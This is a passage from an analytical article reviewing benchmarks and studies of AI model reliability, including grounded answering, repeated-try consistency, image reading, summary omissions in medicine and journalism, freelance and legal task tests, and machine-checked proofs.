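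In the grounding part, each of the 1,719 prompts contains a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. One prompt asks for a summary of the complications reported in a study of older mothers. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) left out requests that needed expertise, mathematics or complex reasoning, and documents that OCR had made unreadable. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, and the longest has 32,000. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, now grade the answers, and they mark an answer wrong if it contains a single unsupported claim. They also fail answers that are too vague to be useful, such as one explaining a fall in revenue by saying that the company "faced challenges".

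The memory part has 2,104 closed-book questions, each with one short answer, such as the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene or the name of the harmonica player on the theme from *The Rockford Files*. Every answer is in Wikipedia, so the models have probably seen it in training. The questions reflect what people look up, but Cheng and colleagues favoured less popular topics and then dropped every question that any of five open models could answer.

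Most of the 1,884 search questions take several steps to answer. One asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave a drug a particular status, and identifies the drug only by its number in a database. All the models use the same search engine. Cheng and colleagues removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

The last part has 1,522 questions about images, such as what genus a butterfly in a photograph belongs to. To pass, an answer must include the essential facts from a list that people prepared, and it must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One model's description of a mural failed because it called the artist's signature white instead of black, although the rest was correct.

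### Documents, memory and search

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed for five of the 15 models, and the average for all 15.

| Model | From a document | From memory | With search | About an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
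| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 55.6 | 40.1 | 69.5 | 36.8 |

Eleven models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5, did better with a document than from memory, as Voss's rule would predict. Gemini 3 Pro did about seven points worse with a document, and Grok 4, o3 and GPT-4.1 also did worse.

Surprisingly, thirteen of the models scored higher with search than with a document, even though a model that searches has to find the right page before it can read it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two exceptions, possibly in part because Cheng and colleagues used Gemini models to remove easy questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the two judges of the document answers, and models tend to favour their own output.

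These scores count a refusal as a failure, which hides much of the effect of search. From memory, Claude 4.5 Opus gave wrong answers to about 55% of the questions, GPT-5 to 31% and Gemini 3 Pro to 22%. With search the figures were 10%, 13% and 12%, so the large differences between the models nearly disappeared, at least on questions with one short answer. The search questions were different from the memory questions, so these figures don't measure how many errors search prevents. HalluHard is better evidence of that, because it asked the same questions with and without search.

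A model's performance on one task was also a poor guide to its performance on another. GPT-5 and o3 scored almost the same when answering from memory, but GPT-5 passed nearly twice as often when given a document. A company that chose o3 for its recall would have had the weaker of the two models for summarising contracts.

### Long answers and short ones

Gemini 3 Pro's results don't count against the rule, because the document answers and the memory answers aren't comparable. A memory answer is a single fact, while a document answer is long and fails if it contains one bad claim.

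Suppose each document answer contains *n* claims, with independent errors. If a share *s* of the answers is entirely right, the share of claims that are right is *s* to the power 1/*n*. With ten claims per answer, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 69.0% would mean that 96.4% of its claims were right, compared with 76.4% from memory. Ten is only an illustration. Under these assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro's claims were more accurate with a document than from memory if its answers averaged more than about 1.4 claims, and more accurate than with search if they averaged a little over two. The calculation is rough because real errors cluster and some answers failed for being vague rather than false. It still seems very likely that the reversal comes from the length of the answers.

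The judges probably also made the document scores too low. On the 320 trial answers, the two judges with their new instructions passed 70% on average, while people passed 79%. Correcting a bias of that size would by itself close Gemini 3 Pro's seven-point gap. The judges were also poor at telling good answers from bad ones. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 35 of the 68 answers that people rejected.

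However, the choice of questions distorts the comparison in the other direction. Cheng and colleagues kept only memory questions that five models had failed to answer correctly, but the document requests were not filtered for difficulty. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 32 points higher with a document than from memory, a gap that would surely shrink if the memory questions were about famous people and capital cities.

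FACTS is consistent with the idea that models are more accurate when they have the source, but it undermines the broader claim that work from a supplied text is dependable. The best score with a document was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%, so about a quarter of its answers had an unsupported claim or failed to do what the user asked. The documents were fairly short, and the requests needed no expertise. The share of individual claims that are correct offers little reassurance to a company that will send the whole answer to a customer.

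The scores date from December 2025, and the pattern may not hold for the models of late 2026. Newer models in FACTS did not always score higher than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory and 20 points higher with search, but 5 points lower with a document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored higher than Claude 4.1 Opus with documents and search, but slightly lower from memory. GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on all four parts. If recall keeps improving faster than faithfulness, more models will have results like Gemini 3 Pro's.

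### Asking the same question again

A single score also doesn't show whether a model fails at random or always on the same questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The Google researchers ran each question six times on 18 models, without tools, and calculated the chance that a model would get all four variants right on four tries each.

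The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which requires 16 right answers out of 16. Small gaps between models were much larger on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and gave 16 right answers in a row 92.4% of the time. If its failures had been independent, the second figure would have been only 70%. It was higher because the model repeatedly failed the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

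Asking a model twice and comparing the answers, which Kalai and colleagues used to make models abstain, can only catch errors that vary between answers. Asking a different model can also fail, because it may make the same error. In one group of four variants about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and mostly got the other three right.

The right measure depends on the job. A company that processes 5,000 invoices once each should use the single-try score, since that determines how many it will have to correct. The stricter measure better reflects a 16-step workflow in which any failure spoils the result. A single successful demonstration is very weak evidence of dependability, because in nearly every group, each of the leading models got at least one of the 16 tries right.

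The 86% is not an estimate for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, although 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished writing the questions. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. The people who tried one question from each group were right 91% of the time, but nobody asked them to repeat it. If their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right about a fifth of the time.

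Inconsistency seems to be a smaller problem with ordinary factual questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. Chatbots also gave outdated figures as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A user who asked again the next day could easily have got the same wrong answer.

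### Reading images

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. An AI judge classified the errors, and a second judge from another company put the share at 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image. But the nine best models also did worse on those questions, scoring 64% to 89% on the stricter measure, compared with 83% to 97% on text-only questions.

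More reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less on vision tasks than on mathematical and symbolic ones. When Kelly and colleagues turned its reasoning effort down from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on the mathematical and symbolic tasks and from 69.9% to 66.8% on the vision tasks. Paying for extra reasoning to read poor scans may therefore be a waste of money.

Misjudging positions and directions caused 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects caused another 23%. Reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills, although people found it one of the easiest. The test pictures, many of them AI-generated, are not much like invoices, and Wang and Shen's computer-generated documents showed that models can read clean pages almost perfectly, so the results are more relevant to forms with handwriting, ticked boxes or arrows. In about one in six failed cases,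 the error involved something partly hidden or drawn over, much as a stamp can cover part of an amount.

Models still have difficulty with images when they are given tools. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer 161 questions about scientific images three times each, using software to inspect the images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 questions (64%) correctly all three times. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) tests models on longer jobs based on files such as engineering drawings and clinical scans. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, meeting 57% of the harder criteria by weight. Those criteria are meant to separate strong models, and the jobs also include writing reports and slides, so the 57% does not measure how often models misread a drawing.

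Scanning can therefore make a grounded task less dependable, even though the answer is on the page. The mistakes are also hard to notice. In Humanity's First Exam, the first judge classed 40% of the failed cases as near misses, where the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, and the second judge classed 32% that way. An invoice total with one wrong digit looks plausible, so the accounts department will find the error only by checking the arithmetic or looking at the scan.

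## Expert grading of summaries and news answers

A doctor or journalist who knows the source can identify facts that a summary leaves out, which detectors such as Vectara's can't do. When these experts grade AI summaries, they usually report more missing than invented information, and many of the errors they consider serious are omissions.

### Short and long summaries of the same meetings

Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, led a test of four chatbots for the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), described in *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025). Her team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Cleveland; Clayton County, Georgia; and Long Beach, New York. Three prompts asked for a short summary of about 200 words and three for a long one of about 500. The team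 ran each prompt five times on each chatbot, producing 120 summaries per meeting, and compared them with summaries that people had spent three to four hours writing. They graded accuracy, invented facts, the amount of information retained, clarity, consistency between runs, and ease of use.

Every chatbot except Gemini wrote better short summaries than people did. The AI versions contained more facts and almost nothing invented. The AI long summaries were much worse. They had only about half the facts in the human ones, and more inventions than the short ones. ChatGPT-4o did best overall, and fewer than 1% of its facts were wrong or invented, but its long summaries were still worse than those people wrote.

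CJR gives only one overall figure for the missing facts, so the test doesn't show which chatbot left out the least. CJR also treats the human summary as the answer key. Two people summarising a three-hour meeting in 500 words would choose somewhat different facts, and CJR does not report how much two human summaries overlap. "Half the facts" may therefore overstate how much important information was missing.

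The test holds the source constant and varies the length of the output, so it is a useful check on Voss's rule. The longer outputs did worse, as the rule predicts, although even 500 words is a tiny fraction of a three-hour transcript. One possible reason is that a meeting's two or three main decisions are easy to identify, while choosing the next twenty facts requires judging what readers will need. CJR recommends AI for short summaries, with a person checking the facts, and for long summaries only as background for a reporter who has no time to read the transcript.

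### Omissions that could harm a patient

Medicine offers better evidence on how serious omissions are, because doctors can judge whether an error would change a patient's treatment. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors check 450 notes a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note, then looked through the transcript for relevant information the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

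| | Unsupported sentences in the notes | Transcript sentences wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Unsupported sentences were more likely than omissions to be major errors (44% compared with 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they produced over three times as many major errors. This is hard to see from the published rates because unsupported sentences are counted as a share of the sentences in the notes, and omissions as a share of those in the transcripts. The transcripts contained nearly four times as many sentences, including many that no doctor would write down, so the 3.45% rate makes omissions look rarer than they are.

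Changing the prompt made a large difference. One prompt told the model that every decision was "life or death" and must be completely accurate. A later version dropped that phrase, gave a more detailed style guide and told the model to write "unknown" where the transcript did not give a condition's status. Over 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from four to one. Having the model first extract a list of facts and then write the note from the list produced 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, although this method sounds safer. The samples are small, and Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, a London company, and were improving their own system during the study.

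They cite earlier research in which notes written by people averaged at least one error and four omissions. Their AI notes averaged 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions, but the figures are hard to compare because the graders and definitions differed. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) makes a fairer comparison. For each of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, physicians graded one summary by a model and one by a physician without knowing which was which. They rated the model's summaries 3.67 out of 5 for quality and the physicians' 3.77, and had no clear preference.

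The same physicians found an average of 2.91 errors in each AI account and 1.82 in each human one. Omissions made up most of the difference, averaging 1.75 per AI account and 0.86 per human one, while invented details were about equally rare in both. The average AI error was no more harmful than the average human error, but the AI accounts had more errors. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the AI accounts averaged 0.84 and the human ones 0.36, both below the score for mild, temporary distress. The reviewers also found the AI accounts more concise, which may partly reflect the omissions.

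A newer system shows a similar pattern. At Stanford, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted hospital summaries overnight, and physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 of them. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), while made-up content was rare (2%). The physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 summaries and a likelihood of moderate harm in one. They knew AI had written the drafts, which could have made them more suspicious or more forgiving.

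Some of the Stanford omissions occurred because the model lacked the information, either because the events happened after it wrote the draft or because the hospital stored the laboratory results outside the notes. In other cases the model had the information but failed to identify it as important. A business would need different remedies for these two problems. Better software can supply missing files, but that won't help when a model overlooks the notice clause in a contract it already has.

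Omissions were also a problem in other hospital studies. Ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts for *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. Most of the feedback was positive, and the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucination was still alarming, because the summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate". *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, found low completeness in only 6.8% of AI summaries and attributed those cases to omissions rather than fabrications.

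People also leave out information when they summarise. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used 70 simulated patient records, and raters scored the AI summary higher overall for 25 of them. One advantage of the AI summaries in those cases was that they had not omitted important information.

There is still little evidence about harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for research on medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed the risks to patients. It also reports hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, a range too wide for an average to mean much.

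### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary can also leave out a few words that limit a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The researchers had concluded that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other drugs. A model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, omitting the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

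Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to see whether the models had generalised the conclusions. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it made a claim about a whole category rather than the group measured, used the present tense rather than the past, or made a recommendation rather than reporting a finding. The table shows how often this happened with 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalised conclusion. The accuracy prompt was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

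| Model | Generalised conclusions, simple prompt | Generalised conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

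Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made every model they tested this way more likely to generalise conclusions, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstracts, it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They recommend making the model report results in the past tense. That instruction is specific, like the ones that worked for Asgari and colleagues, and seems more promising than a general request for accuracy.

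They also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The AI summaries had nearly five times the specialists' odds of a generalised conclusion, though not five times the frequency. If the specialists generalised in 20% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 55%. The comparison covers only three models or their variants, none of them Claude.

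Peters and Chin-Yee's method counts "surgery is associated with fewer cancers" as broader than "surgery was associated with fewer cancers", a difference many readers would not notice. For the older models, the number of summaries counted as overgeneralised is the same as the number that moved from past to present tense. At most 5% of the older models' summaries turned a finding into a recommendation, which could do more damage. The 93% for Llama 3.3 is therefore not the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor.

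*SciZoom* (2026) covers a related but easier task. Two specialists checked 223 AI-written statements of research papers' contributions against the papers themselves. They found 91.7% fully supported and all the rest partly supported. A claim that is true only of some patients or conditions would naturally fall into the second group. The equivalent error in summarising a supplier contract would be to write that the supplier may raise prices, when the clause allows only one increase a year, of no more than 3%.

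### The Australian trial and later comparisons

An early government trial gave AI summaries a bad reputation. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, had Amazon Web Services test them between 15 January and 16 February 2024, according to interest.co.nz. The team tried several models and chose Meta's Llama2-70B. The model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, focusing on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, according to a news report quoted on Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Staff did the same task with identical instructions. Riotact (2024) reports that reviewers found wrong information, a lack of nuance, misplaced context and missed emphasis in some summaries, which turned out to be the AI's.

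One journalist's verdict, "worse than humans in every way", may have been fair for this trial, but the trial used a very small sample of five documents and a model, Llama 2, that came out in 2023. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* notes that, according to the trial's own report, the team had little time to optimise the model. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* adds that ASIC expected future models to do better. People have not always outperformed models since then, as CJR's short summaries and the San Francisco hospital accounts show.

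Raters still preferred human summaries in a much larger test of 2026 models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared existing human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources included very long documents, groups of articles and texts in 24 languages. Three raters ranked the six summaries of each source without knowing which were written by people or models. They ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time.

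The human summaries were better in content, scoring 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for information and faithfulness on scales from 1 to 5, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources and reorganised the material more. The models tended to follow the order of the original, which may partly explain why they miss what a reader would want emphasised.

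Liu and colleagues used crowd workers rather than specialists, and as summarisation researchers they have a stake in showing that the problem is unsolved. But their result does not depend only on the crowd workers, because the five models also judged the summaries and preferred the human ones even more often, 70% to 95% of the time. These figures exclude each model's verdict on its own work. AI judges can evidently recognise a more informative summary when they can compare it with another.

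The same research gives a reason to distrust detectors that check summaries only against the source. People summarising science articles often added explanations from their own knowledge. An automated check against the source alone scored the human summaries below the models' average, but checks against outside evidence put them ahead.

### News answers and the search for sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested assistants that had to find source text themselves, whereas all the tests above gave the model the text to condense. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where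 possible. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters used.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, including missing links and sources that did not support the claim, were the most common, at 31%. Another 20% had significant accuracy problems and 14% lacked necessary context, with some answers counted in more than one category. Gemini raised the total considerably, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the share of answers with at least one significant issue would be about 34%. The rate of significant accuracy problems varied little among the four assistants, from 18% to 22%.

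The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. That is too strong, because the 45% includes accurate answers with no link. The study also does not count separately the cases where an assistant failed to find the right article, chose a bad one, or misreported a good one, so the 45% is not an error rate for summarising.

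Its examples include all three. Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006. Perplexity presented a satirical column as fact. Gemini found the right White House page about American tariffs on Canada and Mexico but misread it, claiming that the tariffs applied to goods related to fentanyl when they were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Supplying a good article would probably have prevented the first two errors, which are failures of selection, but it would not have prevented the third.

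CJR's team tested the selection of papers separately by asking five AI research tools for papers related to four published studies. Most found less than 6% of the papers cited in those studies, and often none. Researchers might reasonably cite different papers, so the mismatches were not necessarily all errors. But the tools also disagreed with one another, and some gave different results a few days later.

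Assistants also have trouble with the text they find, most clearly when they quote it. Of 1,053 answers that included quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. Perplexity, for instance, cited a BBC article in which a union leader objected to "savage pay cuts", but quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions". Copying a sentence is about the easiest task that relies on a source text, and ordinary software can check whether the quoted words appear in the source.

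The rate of significant issues also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, and some still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

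The journalists who graded the answers knew that AI had written them. Their employers compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how the assistants use their work. No one graded answers by journalists on the same scale, so the study can't show how much worse the assistants are than people. The graders found at least a minor issue in 81% of answers, which suggests a strict standard that some published journalism might not meet. These objections matter less for plain errors, such as the wrong pope or an altered quotation.

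The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

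## Tests on whole pieces of work: freelance projects, business documents and code

Voss's advice for jobs that need more text than the user supplies was to "forget about it". Freelance projects are a hard test of that advice, because the client sends a short description and some files and expects a finished animation, floor plan or report. In one test of such projects, the best AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) did at least as well as a professional on 2.5% of them in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% in November 2026.

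### The Remote Labor Index

Both figures come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The researchers collected 240 projects, mostly past jobs bought from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include video games, product designs, building plans and data analysis. They took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less, and their average price was $633. The test excludes jobs that need a team or conversations with the client.

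Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives acceptance rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Advice to forget about using agents for these projects was good in 2025 but is now out of date for many of them. A client who gave them all to Fable 5.2 would still have to reject more than half of the results.

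The 41.3% is probably less certain than the 2.5%. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but almost every project failed, and two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The evaluators spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. The rate is also a share of projects, not of their value. Manus, the agent that managed 2.5% of the projects, earned only 1.2% of the money, so it mostly succeeded at the cheaper ones.

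Mazeika and colleagues read about 400 of the evaluators' explanations to find out why the 2025 agents failed. They judged 46% of the agents' work to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, while 18% had corrupt or unusable files and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. Some work had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Many agents couldn't check their own work when that meant looking at it or trying it out, as with buildings and games.

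These explanations are a year old, so they only suggest why Fable 5.2 still fails on 59% of the projects. Broken files and missing parts are the easiest faults for an agent to detect by itself. Poor visual quality seems more likely to persist, because current models have so much trouble with images.

Length doesn't explain the failures very well. The 2025 agents did well at writing reports, which can be long, and at making logos, which are small, but they drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, although the sketches were in the files. In the successful projects, the difficulty lay mainly in handling text or in producing a single image or sound.

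### Better than a rival, or good enough

In the same month, OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test in which models did much better. Its tasks came from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of experts. Mazeika and colleagues accept that models are close to people on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and administration, but argue that performance on these tasks doesn't measure whether a model can complete a whole project.

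Newer GDPval results are harder to interpret. The overview in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* describes the current version, in which judges choose the better of two models' work without knowing which model produced which. Artificial Analysis uses these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict how often one player will beat another. A high rating means that a model usually beats its rivals, but a client might still reject everything it made.

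The Remote Labor Index reports both kinds of score and shows how large the difference can be. In 2025 Manus had an Elo rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, on a scale that sets the professionals at 1,000. That 98-point gap means evaluators should prefer Manus about 64% of the time, yet both agents failed on more than 97% of the projects.

Models can also rank differently on preference and on fitness. AA-Briefcase, another test of business documents, scores work against a list of requirements and gives an Elo rating. On Anthropic's page, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon score almost the same against the requirements, at 61.2% and 61.8%, but Opus has a rating of 1800 and Carbon 1611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Opus's work about three times out of four. Fable 5.2 meets more of the requirements than Opus, at 66.1%, but has a slightly lower rating. Judges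 may have good reasons for preferring Opus, such as clearer writing, but those reasons are little help to a company that needs every required item in the document.

### Legal work and the cost of a hallucination

A test from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, comes closer to measuring fitness for use. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. In a public example, the model gets the contracts of a company that is up for sale and has to write a report on the clauses that apply if the owner changes. Three AI judges check the report against a list of criteria. In Artificial Analysis' version 1.1, they also check it against the contracts. A report that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

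The top score is 20.8%, by OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, although it meets 94.4% of the individual criteria. Small error rates add up, as they do with fields on an invoice. If a task had 27 independent criteria, a model with a 94.4% chance of meeting each would meet them all 21% of the time. A supervising lawyer would often correct a report with one gap rather than discard it, so the 20.8% is best read as the share of reports that need no correction.

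The leaderboard shows scores only with the hallucination rule applied, so it doesn't directly show how much the rule lowers them. Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 14.2% at the launch of the previous version, but the tasks, judges and models have all changed since. Vals AI, another testing company, provides a better comparison. It counts a Harvey task as resolved if the work meets every criterion.

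| Model | Criteria met, Vals AI | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis | All criteria met, Vals AI | Score with the hallucination rule, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 93.8% | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 96.1% | 95.5% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 96.0% | 95.1% | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen4 Max | 95.7% | 91.2% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |

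GPT-6.2 Astra ranks last of the four models without the rule and first with it. Meta's two Muse models lose about half of their score or more, even though they meet nearly the same number of criteria in both tests. Qwen4 Max also loses more than half, but it did worse on the criteria in the second test, so the rule probably explains less of its fall. These comparisons are suggestive rather than exact because the two companies may have used different tasks, judges and settings.

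For the models that hallucinated least, the hallucination counts put a firmer limit on how much the rule can have lowered their scores. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so at most about 3% of its tasks can have contained one, and the rule can't have lowered its score by more than about three points. At the other extreme, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any of the models ranked above it, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. A list of required points gives a report credit for including them but doesn't penalise it for anything else it says.

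Fable 5.2, which did very well on freelance projects, scored only 7.2% on this test. It cost about $40 per task, while Astra for Law cost $7.

The example task also fits the length rule poorly. Under that rule, models should do well at condensing many contracts into one report. A good model gets most of the points right, but even the best one seldom produces a complete report without a mistake.

### Errors that a machine can filter out

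No existing program can confirm that a legal report is complete and correct. Programmers do have automatic checks for code, which vary in strength. A *compiler*, which translates a program into instructions the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. It will often catch invented functions and packages like those in HalluHard. *Tests* run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, but they don't check any other inputs. A *proof checker* can cover every input. The model must write a logical argument that the program always behaves as specified, and the checker verifies each step.

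A strict checker makes an unreliable model much more useful. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a proof, and the checker never accepts an invalid one. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Without the checker, the user would have 50 attempts, about five of them valid, and no easy way to tell which. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but it can also use the checker's error messages to correct later attempts.

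Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large use of this method, a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Google already ran *fuzz tests* on these libraries, feeding each program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned these tests into formal specifications, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail.

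The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is too much for a person to read, but the proof checker Rocq checks every step. OpenNET reports that, while writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured text.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee. It covers 239 specific entry points to the libraries, for programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated machine with a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove safe, so 123 is the number of successes, not a success rate. A proof that a library never crashes also doesn't show that it gives the right answer.

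### Seventeen million lines from a short statement

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest counterexample to the length rule. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a function closely connected with the prime numbers can equal zero. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

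The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
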